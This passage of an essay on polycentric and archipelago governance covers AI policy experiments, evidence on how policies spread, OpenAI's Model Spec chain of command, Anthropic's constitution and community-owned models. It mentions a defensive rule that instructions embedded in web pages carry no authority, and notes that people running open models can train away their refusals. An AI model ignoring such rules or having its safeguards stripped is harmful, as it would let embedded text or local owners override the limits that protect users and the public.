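But people can use a chatbot hosted on another island. If a permissive island's chatbot is popular with children on a strict one, the strict island can try to block it, though teenagers are good at evading blocks, or it can appeal to the common authority. Alexander's UniGov forbids islands to broadcast unwanted media at one another, so it would have to decide whether a chatbot that a child sought out counts as a broadcast. It would also have to decide whether an island that permits romantic chatbots has broken UniGov's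 laws on child-rearing. With 100 islands, 4,950 pairs could bring such disputes, and all of them would go to UniGov.

UniGov would judge cases under laws that it wrote and that its own army enforces. In the United States, xAI and the Justice Department had to take Minnesota and Colorado to courts that neither side controlled. An archipelago could add an independent court to check UniGov, and perhaps a council of islands to appoint the judges. Each addition would make the common government safer by bringing back some of the overlapping authorities that the archipelago was meant to avoid.

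## Learning from places that answer differently

Letting authorities answer the same question differently creates conflicts between them. Advocates of both the archipelago and polycentric governance expect that it also lets people compare the results and adopt the answers that turn out best. Nozick used this argument for his framework of communities. The American judge Louis Brandeis made a similar case for federalism in 1932, when he wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the others.

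### Polycentric democracy

The philosopher Julian Müller (2019), in *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice*, turns this argument into a theory of how a divided society should govern itself. He describes today's democratic institutions as a truce that benefits everyone, though every faction is dissatisfied and would replace them with its own ideal if it could persuade the rest. To judge whether a society could do better, he imagines a jury with a member from every major faction, including utilitarians, egalitarians and libertarians. A proposal passes if the jury finds that it is conclusively justified, or that it would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He argues that the theories of John Rawls, of James Buchanan, and of Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson all fail because they try to reduce or contain disagreement, which gives at least one juror a reason to veto them.

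Müller proposes to use the disagreement through a polycentric democracy, in which many highly autonomous polities try out different institutions and compete for members within a common framework that citizens supervise democratically. People who disagree deeply can then live under institutions they consider just rather than ones they find oppressive, which makes conflict less likely. The polities also produce evidence for and against rival ideals. A socialist and a libertarian who would never persuade each other in a debate could each point to a working example, and other people could copy it or move there. Dissenters could try their idea without first winning over a majority.

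Müller's polycentric democracy is close to what Nozick and Kukathas propose, but he thinks it is better for learning. Nozick's central authority only protects rights, and Kukathas wants almost no central authority. Müller's common framework also organises competition among polities, and it is accountable to voters. Despite its name, polycentric democracy resembles an archipelago more than the Ostroms' overlapping bodies, because each polity chooses many of its institutions as a package.

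One reviewer objected that some creeds are meant to govern all of society, such as Catholic integralism, which holds that the state should serve the Church's purposes. Its followers may prefer today's truce, which leaves some hope of converting everyone, to a polity of their own. The reviewer also doubted that enough people would leave their families, friends and traditions for better institutions. If few people move, migration is weak evidence of which institutions are best, and those who do move may be moving for work.

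### Changing one rule at a time

Letting people found any community they like may not be the best way to learn from communities. In *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, Manor (2023) argues that the moral case for letting people live by their own values requires the freedom to form, join and leave communities as they please, as Kukathas and Nozick propose, but that learning which rules cause which results requires controls, such as limits on how far the communities may differ.

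Suppose two islands set the same writing test, and pupils on the island that bans AI in schools score 6 points higher. That island also has smaller classes and a longer school day, so the ban may not explain the higher scores.

| Difference on the island that bans AI | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +5 |
| Longer school day | +3 |
| AI ban | −2 |
| All three together | +6 |

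Observers see only the total, so they may credit the ban even though it lowered scores. More islands help only if they combine the policies differently. If every strict island has all three policies and every permissive island has none, observers can't separate the ban's effect from the effects of the other two, whether there are two islands or a hundred.

School authorities in the same region share most conditions outside their schools, such as the local economy and the police. They may still differ in class size, so the clearest evidence of a rule's effect comes when one authority changes only that rule.

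| | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that bans AI | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Authority that changes nothing | 55 | 59 | +4 |

The authority with the ban still has higher scores, but it improved by 1 point less than the other. If the two would otherwise have improved equally, the ban reduced its improvement by 1 point. An island can also change one rule at a time, but islands that differ in nearly everything are less likely to have improved equally without the change, so comparing them is less reliable.

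Letting people choose their authority makes comparison harder in both arrangements. In Frey's scheme, families who join the school jurisdiction without AI may also read more at home, so their children might do better under any rule. One remedy is to draw lots when a school has too many applicants, and compare the children who won places with those who lost.

When many schools change the same rule, researchers can study its effects, as they have with phone bans in American schools. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,600 schools that make pupils lock their phones in pouches with others across the country (Education Week, 2026). Because the schools adopted pouches at different times, the researchers could compare changes across schools, as in the example above. Phone use fell substantially, but the average effect on test scores was close to zero.

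Governments rarely change just one rule. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, examined 13 databases of social policies, most of them covering countries or American states. For 65 per cent of the policies, other policies in the same database explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in where and when governments adopted the policy. In simulations, this overlap multiplied the variance of a policy's estimated effect by a median of 57. Because the margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, a margin of 1 point would become about 7.5 points.

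This problem could affect single-issue bodies as well as islands. Many of the overlapping policies concerned one subject, such as cannabis, and a body responsible for that subject could adopt them all together. School AI bans have the same problem because they follow closely on phone bans, so researchers will have to separate the effects of the two. Two-thirds of American states passed laws restricting phones in schools in the three years before May 2026, according to the New York Times' *Did School Cellphone Bans Work?* (2026).

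Defenders of the archipelago can answer that some rules work only in combination. For example, pupils might learn to write better only if they go without AI both at school and at home.

| Average writing score | AI allowed at school | AI banned at school |
|---|---|---|
| AI allowed at home | 50 | 50 |
| AI banned at home | 50 | 56 |

Suppose a town allows AI at school and at home, and there is a gain only if it is banned in both places. A trial that changed only one of the two rules would show no effect, while an island that banned both uses would show the gain. Under polycentric governance, some strict families will send their children to strict schools and others to permissive ones, so all four combinations may occur. Comparing an island that bans both uses with one that allows both would cover only two combinations, so nobody could tell whether the gain came from one ban or from both.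 Islands are still the better test if the benefit appears only when a whole community takes part.

### Whether governments copy what works

Experiments help other places only if those places use the results. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) found strong evidence that, between 1998 and 2001, American states were more likely to imitate other states' children's health insurance policies if those policies were successful. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and for changes made by legislatures instead of administrative agencies.

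More recent and much broader evidence is less encouraging. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s and estimated how much a state's odds of adopting a law depended on whether the states most like it already had. The table gives some of their estimates as percentages. Each figure compares a state whose most similar states have adopted the law much more often than chance would predict with one whose most similar states have adopted it about as often as other states.

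| How states are alike | Increase in the odds of adoption, 1970s | Increase in the odds of adoption, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Close to one another | 43% | 52% |
| Similar votes for president | 11% | 62% |
| Same party controls the whole state government | No consistent effect | 90% |

Voters' opinions do not seem to explain the change. When DellaVigna and Kim controlled for surveys of voters' policy views, the estimate for party control barely changed. One of their examples is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under the Affordable Care Act. Republican-leaning states were slow to join or stayed out, even though the federal government paid at least 90 per cent of the cost for newly eligible people and a larger share of these states' residents would have benefited.

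DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the laws worked, and most of their results are correlations. Among a smaller set of laws whose effects economists had estimated, party politics had become more important to the spread of effective and ineffective laws alike. So states may still learn from one another, but increasingly from political allies. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) adds that lawmakers may be watching which policies win votes rather than which ones work.

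Political parties matter less in bodies that handle one subject, so these bodies might be better at learning from other places. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by comparing the advice about AI that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had given schools. It found no significant link between a state's politics and the topics its guidance covered, but it recorded only whether a document addressed a topic, not what the document recommended.

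The departments were not learning much from one another's experience either. Only 8 of their 61 citations of other states' work involved adopting something specific, and most of the 61 were to a few early publishers such as Oregon and Washington. By contrast, 28 of the 36 documents cited TeachAI, an initiative that the non-profit Code.org helped to launch, and Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word. If places share a template, they have less variety to learn from, and a mistake in it can spread to all of them.

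*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of American cities, found that larger cities were better able to learn from others and less likely to simply imitate them. This is a problem for a polycentric order with thousands of small boards, and for an archipelago of small islands. A wider authority could help by collecting results and publishing them in a form that a part-time school board can use.

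Places may also have too little reason to experiment. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has an even chance of finding a policy worth 1. A district on its own should run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. If an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 0.25, so the expected gain is less than the cost and the district does better to wait.

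*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) uses a model of this kind to show that districts may choose experiments that are less useful to their neighbours, so that the neighbours have to run their own. The effect is strongest between similar districts. Very different districts are less tempted to wait for each other's results, which favours the archipelago, but those results are also less useful to them. In the model, a central government that will later impose one policy on everyone can improve matters, because each district then wants to develop the policy that is chosen. This incentive suits technical questions better than value questions, because some districts end up under a policy they like less.

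Places can also act before the evidence is available. The economist David Figlio told Chalkbeat (*A new study confirms a hunch*, 2025) that action on school phones "far surpasses the available evidence". Most state phone laws passed before the national study appeared.

### Disagreement about which results count

Even a perfect trial can show only a policy's effects, and people may disagree about how much each one matters. In the study of phone pouches, test scores rose modestly in high schools, particularly in mathematics, but fell slightly in middle schools. Disciplinary incidents rose in the first year, and pupils' well-being fell but later improved. Parents who accept all these findings can still disagree about whether to keep the pouches.

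Suppose a trial finds that AI tutors raise mathematics scores by 6 points and lower scores for unaided writing by 3. If a parent gives mathematics a weight of *w* and writing a weight of 1 − *w*, the overall effect in that parent's eyes is

6*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 3

This is positive only if *w* is greater than one third. The trial can establish the 6 and the 3, but not *w*.

Müller expects experiments to reduce "shallow" disagreement, which concerns facts, and relies on separate polities to defuse "deep" disagreement about justice and the good life. The argument that communities can learn from one another's experiments is therefore strongest where a dispute about values is partly a dispute about facts. Some people oppose romantic chatbots for minors because they expect harm, and good evidence of no harm might change their minds, but others would object even if the children thrived. A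 trial would teach almost nothing about whether deleting an AI system is a kind of killing, because neither a town that allowed deletion nor one that forbade it would learn whether the systems were conscious.

A trial can also change the standards by which people judge it. Manor argues that a different minimum wage would probably leave people's outlook much as it was, while living off the grid could change how they see the world. Pupils who grow up with AI tutors may come to care less about unaided writing, while those who grow up without them may come to prize it. Both groups may approve of their own schooling, in which case satisfaction surveys would favour both systems. Manor still counts these changes as a benefit, because a society whose members have lived in different ways has more perspectives to draw on. This is the best argument about learning for the archipelago, since whole ways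 of life are more likely than single rules to change people's outlook.

### Trials that cannot be undone

Learning by trial and error assumes that people can correct their errors. New York and Los Angeles can reverse their school AI rules, but a child goes through each grade only once. If a ban leaves pupils unprepared for work, or an AI tutor leaves them unable to write without it, a later policy change will mainly help younger children.

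Short trials reduce this risk but can mislead. A school that had given up its phone pouches after a year would have seen mainly the disruption. New York's one-year moratorium on AI may also be too short to reveal its effects.

People in a trial may also not have agreed to it. Mill defended experiments by people who accept the risks themselves, but a political experiment also covers those who voted against it and children who had no vote. A trial of romantic chatbots for 13-year-olds would need much stronger evidence of safety beforehand than a trial of blunt assistants for adults, who can switch them off. No local trial is possible for some questions, such as whether to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

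Where a trial is acceptable, starting small limits the harm it can do. New York is doing this with its supervised projects for some high-school pupils. It also helps if the body that can stop the trial is not the one that designed it, because officials who have staked their reputation on a policy have reason to prolong it. Under polycentric governance, a child-protection agency could end a school's experiment over the school's objections. In an archipelago, the island government that began the experiment would also decide whether it had failed, unless the common authority could intervene.

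## Layers of authority over how AI systems behave

When an AI company changes its model's default behaviour, it experiments on millions of people who did not ask to take part. Its staff decide how blunt the assistant should be, what it will refuse to do, and which of these settings a school, a church or a single user may alter. Some writers want many centres of authority to share these decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, already publish rules that divide the decisions among the company, its business customers and individual users.

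### Disagreement as a permanent condition

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply polycentric governance to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They object to the common aim of aligning AI with "human values" because it assumes there is a single set of values to find. They think this aim rests on an Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without the assumption of convergence.

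Leibo and colleagues treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. They answer that societies rely on courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which work even when many people dislike the results. Some people accept a judge's ruling because they think the court is legitimate, while others fear punishment, profit from the system or simply follow habit. Leibo and colleagues add that stable societies spread power among several centres, so that no single group or AI system can dominate the rest.

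The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the opposing view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. On this view, many disagreements about values come from mistakes that reflection would correct. History offers some support, since defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people, and hardly anyone now believes those claims or defends slavery. Yudkowsky did not assume that people would agree about everything, and wanted the AI to act only where their extrapolated wishes cohered.

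Leibo and colleagues reply that many disagreements have survived more education, more information and more time to think. This is weak evidence about what would happen under ideal conditions, since nobody has ever lived under them. But a school that needs an AI policy this year cannot wait for ideal conditions, so the case for dividing authority holds even if Yudkowsky is right about the distant future. The two views have different implications for irreversible decisions. Someone who expects people to agree eventually has a reason to postpone such decisions, while someone who expects permanent disagreement has no such reason and needs a fair procedure now.

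Leibo and colleagues go further and largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, on the grounds that standards of evidence also vary between communities. This claim is a problem for polycentric governance, because overlapping authorities settle conflicts most easily by rules based on facts that anyone can check. The groundwater pumpers of Los Angeles, for example, could bargain because they all had the same engineers' report. Leibo and colleagues themselves still separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that it could not, and that more modest distinction is enough for their proposal.

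They propose four design principles for AI systems.

| Principle | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The system has information about who is using it, where and for what | This takes personal data |
| Community customisation | Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within wider limits | Someone has to set the limits |
| Continual adaptation | The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval | A group that punishes dissent would teach the system to do the same |
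| Polycentric governance | Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters | Their decisions can conflict |

Leibo and colleagues argue that appropriate behaviour for an AI system depends on its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that provides corporate technical support. A model that receives only the user's typed words cannot tell whether the user is in a quiet library or a casino, so its developers make its behaviour bland enough for the least tolerant setting. A more intelligent model would have the same problem, because it would still have to suit everybody at once. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many specialised systems, which could all branch from one general model whose provider maintains the basic safety limits.

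The proposal is weakest on how the four authorities relate to each other. Leibo and colleagues say that each should have defined roles and responsibilities, but they don't say which should prevail when a platform and a community disagree. They also worry about any one party gaining overwhelming power, yet a single company that supplied the base model for thousands of communities would have a good deal of power.

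### Letting agents bargain

Sébastien Krier, one of Leibo's co-authors, expects AI to reduce the number of conflicts that need an authority. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and a neighbour would strike a deal that left both better off than a ban or unrestricted pollution would. Such deals are rare because finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result usually costs more than the deal is worth. Krier thinks personal AI agents that know their users' preferences could do all of this for almost nothing.

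For example, a taxi driver might save $6 by cutting through a residential street whose 20 households would each accept 20 cents to let the taxi through. Paying them would take $4, so a deal would create a gain of $2. If it costs $1 to reach each household, the $20 of bargaining costs rule out the deal, and the town is likely to impose a ban instead. If agents can negotiate for 1 cent per household, bargaining costs 20 cents and leaves $1.80 to share. Krier adds that if a neighbour is in labour and needs the road, everyone's agents could drop the price to zero, because people want her to get to hospital.

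Even when bargaining is easy, people have an incentive to overstate their price. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a club, in which each privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single offer. He argues that owners do best by being honest, since overstating may kill the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. But suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the project is worth $120,000 to the developer. The lowest common price all three would accept is $30,000, or $90,000 in total. If any of them claims $38,000 instead, the developer still agrees, at $114,000, and that owner gains $8,000. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a deal is worth to them, and either may walk away, no procedure can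 guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through without an outside subsidy. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but requires an authority that can levy the tax.

Krier would settle commercial matters by money and community values by votes that count equally whatever a person's wealth. He gives the character of a neighbourhood as an example of a community value, but elsewhere he describes a developer paying homeowners to accept an ugly building, which settles the same question by money. Someone has to decide which method applies, and the agents cannot bargain over that without first choosing a method. They also need starting rights, such as a right to quiet or a right to make noise, because these determine who pays whom. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply only because he needs the cash. Krier accepts this and leaves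 the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

Agents would sit inside three nested layers, which Krier compares to Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, which would bar agents from helping users commit fraud or obtain materials for a bioweapon. Within the law, each provider sets its own terms and may refuse topics it considers harmful. Within those terms, the agent works for the user. Krier relies on competition to keep providers loyal, since dissatisfied users can switch. The simulations in which leaders exploited members they could easily replace give some reason to doubt this. Switching is also harder when an agent has spent years learning its user's habits, unless the user can take that profile to a rival. Krier wants users to control their profiles, and his argument from competition depends on it.

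Krier concedes that none of this helps against catastrophic risks. Someone who intends to release a pathogen will not bargain, and no payment could compensate for the result, so he leaves the prevention of such acts to the state. Both the archipelago and polycentric governance also assign this task to a wider authority. But the outermost layer of his scheme is national law, with no authority above the states, and a dangerous model can cross borders.

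### Who can change which rule

OpenAI's main rulebook for its models is a public document called the *Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, every rule has one of five levels of authority. The table shows who can change each kind of rule within a conversation. "Developers" are the businesses and individuals who build apps on OpenAI's models.

| Level of the rule | Who can change it | Example |
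|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary by product or by the user's age |
| Developer | Developers | Give medical or legal information without replacing a professional |
| User | Developers and users, by saying so explicitly | Be objective |
| Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

A user can override the guideline on swearing implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. But overriding the guideline on objectivity takes an explicit instruction, so that the model's factual stance does not drift without the user noticing. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Instructions that the model finds in web pages or documents have no authority unless someone with higher authority grants it.

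The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the update reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also updates the chain of command and removes most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

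Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Its document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, mostly explains Anthropic's reasons so that the model can use judgment in situations nobody foresaw. For the highest stakes, Anthropic keeps a short list of "hard constraints" that no customer or user can switch off, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Businesses that build on Claude may adjust its other defaults within Anthropic's limits, and may widen or narrow what their own users can adjust.

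The constitution also gives users a few protections that a business cannot remove. Claude should tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should offer basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These protections resemble Shachar's proposal for minority communities, in which a member whom one authority has failed can turn to a second. Anthropic protects users from businesses, but neither users nor businesses have comparable protection from Anthropic. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar praises the company for being open even about the uncomfortable point that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and businesses.

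### One request, from the top down

Suppose a congregation builds a study app on one of OpenAI's models. An adult member asks the app to be brutally honest about whether her plan to open a bakery is hopeless, and says it can swear.

1. At root level, OpenAI forbids nothing about bakeries, so the request passes.
2. At system level, the rules for younger users do not apply to her.
3. At developer level, the congregation has told the app to speak from within its faith and never to swear. The model should do both.
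4. At user level, she has asked for brutal honesty, and nobody above her has ruled that out.
5. At guideline level, OpenAI's own preferences about tone and length fill in whatever nobody else has specified.

The member should therefore get a harsh verdict in the terms of her faith, without the swearing. OpenAI, the congregation and the member have each decided part of the answer, and she can still ask another app for what this one leaves out. This is close to what advocates of polycentric governance would recommend for deciding how blunt or devout an assistant should be.

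The result is different if a 15-year-old asks the same app to be her boyfriend. OpenAI has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse sexualised role-play with them. OpenAI also lists romantic role-play among the subjects that call for extra care, and in August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relational conversation are appropriate for teenagers. Neither the girl nor the congregation can relax these principles. Her parents have no level of their own in the chain of command. They can use ChatGPT's parental controls, but OpenAI designs those and decides what they cover.

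AI models also do not always follow their written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended habits and cannot cover every situation. A congregation that forbids swearing in its app therefore has less control over the app's output than a school has over the contents of its printed textbooks.

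### What public consultation has changed

Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes but gives no total. For a pilot before the February 2025 version, it asked about 1,000 people to review proposed rules and examples of the model's behaviour. Later that year it surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and compared their preferences with the Spec. OpenAI credited this process with several improvements in the September 2025 revision, including clearer wording on when the model should keep OpenAI's and developers' instructions confidential. It did not adopt everything participants favoured, and turned down a proposal to let its models write political messages tailored to particular groups.

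Anthropic ran a more ambitious exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution", which overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. They then trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on tests covering nine social categories and did as well as the other in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution it used for Claude.

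Voters fell into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that both groups supported. They therefore left out a proposal that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and an opposing one that put individual liberty before collective welfare. This is a sensible way to write rules that must cover everyone, but it leaves open the questions that divide people, which an archipelago or a polycentric order is meant to handle.

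Both companies have asked the public for advice, but Ostrom's third design principle requires that most people under a set of rules can help change them. The pumpers of West Basin could refuse to sign an agreement, as Hawthorne did. People who dislike the Model Spec can comment on it or use another company's model.

### Shared and local norms on Reddit

Online forums have more experience than AI companies in combining common rules with local ones. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each forum, or subreddit, under rules that the company sets for the whole site. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and his colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. For each subreddit, they trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 programs on the removed comments to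 estimate how many subreddits would have removed each one.

The norms fell into three layers. Most of the subreddits would have removed some kinds of comment, such as racist abuse, personal attacks and pornographic links. Groups of subreddits shared other norms, and some norms belonged to a single subreddit. Leibo and colleagues would predict this pattern of a thin common layer and thicker local ones. It also suggests that a site-wide authority does not need to write most of the rules.

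One of the eight site-wide norms the researchers found concerned political arguments about Donald Trump. Moderators in many subreddits removed such comments, but which side they removed depended on the subreddit. A rule for AI against "harmful political content" could similarly win broad support from people who would apply it to opposing views.

Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to AI. Reddit's company-wide policy already banned some of this material, so part of the agreement may reflect that policy rather than the moderators' own views. Reddit users also choose their subreddits and can belong to dozens at once, so a strict forum restricts them little. A pupil whose school has chosen one assistant does not have that freedom.

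### Authority on loan

Reddit's moderators, and the developers and users covered by OpenAI's Model Spec, hold authority that the company can change or take back. In June 2023 thousands of moderators closed their subreddits to protest against new charges for outside apps, and Reddit warned some who stayed closed that it could replace them. OpenAI writes in the Spec that it "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to developers and users once its root rules are satisfied. It has revised the document at least five times since September 2025 and can change the terms again. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever held the top level in the February 2025 version could change the other rules.

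In polycentric theory, this chain of command is decentralisation, with a developer in the position of a ministry's regional office. Its levels are strictly ranked, so they hardly overlap. In the Chicago villages, the county sheriff handled serious crime while the village force ran patrols, and neither outranked the other on everything. In the chain of command, the higher level prevails on every subject it addresses, so it is always clear whose instruction the model should follow.

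Independent centres exist outside the chain. New York's law on companion chatbots binds OpenAI whatever it writes in the Spec, and rival companies write their own outer rules, though there are only a few such companies. Within one company, a practice has to get past every level above the user, but a user choosing between companies needs only one that allows it. This suits tastes in tone or religion, because a person whom one company refuses can go to another. It is dangerous for pathogens because of the unilateralist's curse, and even a root rule that nobody can change covers only one company's models. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly leaving a gap in their protection, the chance of at least one gap would be about 23 per cent.

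The arrangement would become more polycentric if outside bodies could write a layer of rules that the companies could not withdraw. A law might require every provider of classroom assistants to follow the local school authority's settings, and to accept a congregation's or a parent's settings for use at home. A pupil would then be under the school's rules in lessons and the family's in the evening, on the same device and whichever company supplied the model. At present, expert bodies mostly give advice, as the American Psychological Association did when it reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for teenagers. Outside layers would also bring back the conflicts between overlapping authorities that a strict ranking avoids, so they are worth having mainly for questions the company has no special claim to decide.

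### Many centres, one model

Dividing authority among several centres protects people from mistakes only if the centres make different ones, which is less likely when they all consult the same model. Using different models only partly solves this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from different companies therefore offer less independent judgment than their number suggests, though still more than a single model shared by every centre.

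Five regulators with vetoes, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, would all fail only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵) if they judged independently. Now suppose that with probability *s* they all rely on the same AI assessment, which is itself wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that nobody blocks the release is

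0.2*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2⁵

| Chance that all five rely on one assessment (*s*) | Chance that nobody blocks a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% |

A one-in-ten chance that regulators rely on the same AI model makes failure about 60 times as likely. Similarly, if a thousand school boards draft their AI policies with the same assistant, the policies may be so alike that nobody will learn much by comparing them. Requiring some regulators to use different models, or none, would help more than adding regulators who use the same one.

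### Models that communities own

An archipelagist can answer that communities should not borrow authority from a company. Companies already publish some models that anyone can run. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released two for teams that want to customise a model on their own infrastructure. A religious community could retrain such a model on its own texts and run it on its own machines. No company could then change the model's behaviour, and the community would no longer have to fit its way of life within a company's limits.

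This gives communities much firmer control over their own norms than the Model Spec does. It also isolates them less than it seems to, because members can use the community's model for religious questions and another one for tax returns. A community that allowed this would act as a single-issue jurisdiction. It would be a general-purpose one only if it forbade its members to use any other model, and a child who grew up there might then hear about the outside world only from a system the elders had trained.

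Communities that owned their AI models would still share errors, because few can afford to train a capable model from scratch. Most would adapt one of a small number of published models and inherit its mistakes. Ownership also removes the outer limits on a model's behavior, since whoever runs a model on their own machines has the highest level of authority over it and can often train away its refusals. If a hundred communities had their own models, someone in any of them could remove the safeguard against helping to design a pathogen. The archipelago's common authority would therefore have to restrict distribution to models that were safe to hand out.

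A third arrangement would give ownership to a wider group. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies institutions that manage parts of AI collectively, as an alternative to both companies and the state. It separates five layers that people could hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models), and energy. It then assesses which of Ostrom's eight design principles each institution applies. The examples include data cooperatives, whose members control the use of their data; public supercomputing programmes in the United States and Europe; and BigScience, a research collaboration that built an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer in France.

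Computing power fits Ostrom's theory well. Two groups cannot use the same chip at the same moment, so a shared cluster needs limits, monitors and a way to settle disputes, much as a groundwater basin does. Data and models fit less obviously, since copying them leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán, following Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, argues that the work of checking, documenting and hosting them is scarce, so a commons can still collapse if everyone downloads them without helping to maintain them. He also lists weaknesses of the approach, including free-riding, the concentration of computing power, and companies that call their models open while keeping control of what matters.

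His classification shows that such institutions exist, but it does not test whether they govern better than companies. Sharing a resource also would not settle what the resulting model should do. People who own a supercomputer together want it to run well, but they may still disagree about whether a model trained on it should speak from within a faith. Common ownership would let members vote to change defaults they disliked, under rules they had helped write. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its users this. Members could also keep the shared rules few and let each group set its own defaults within them.

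| Arrangement | Who writes the outermost rules | How a group gets a different default | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's layers | The company, within the law | It uses whatever room the company leaves | The company can change the terms |
| Models that single communities own | Each community | It retrains its own model | Anyone who runs a model can remove its limits |
| A model held as a commons | The members together | It votes, or uses the room that members leave | Members may not pay for upkeep |

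A commons also needs a boundary on who can use it, and publishing a model removes that boundary. BigScience's licence forbids certain harmful uses of its model, but BigScience cannot monitor people who have downloaded a copy or take the copy back. A commons that kept its model on its own computers could monitor use and exclude people who broke the rules, but it would become another organisation whose staff users have to trust.
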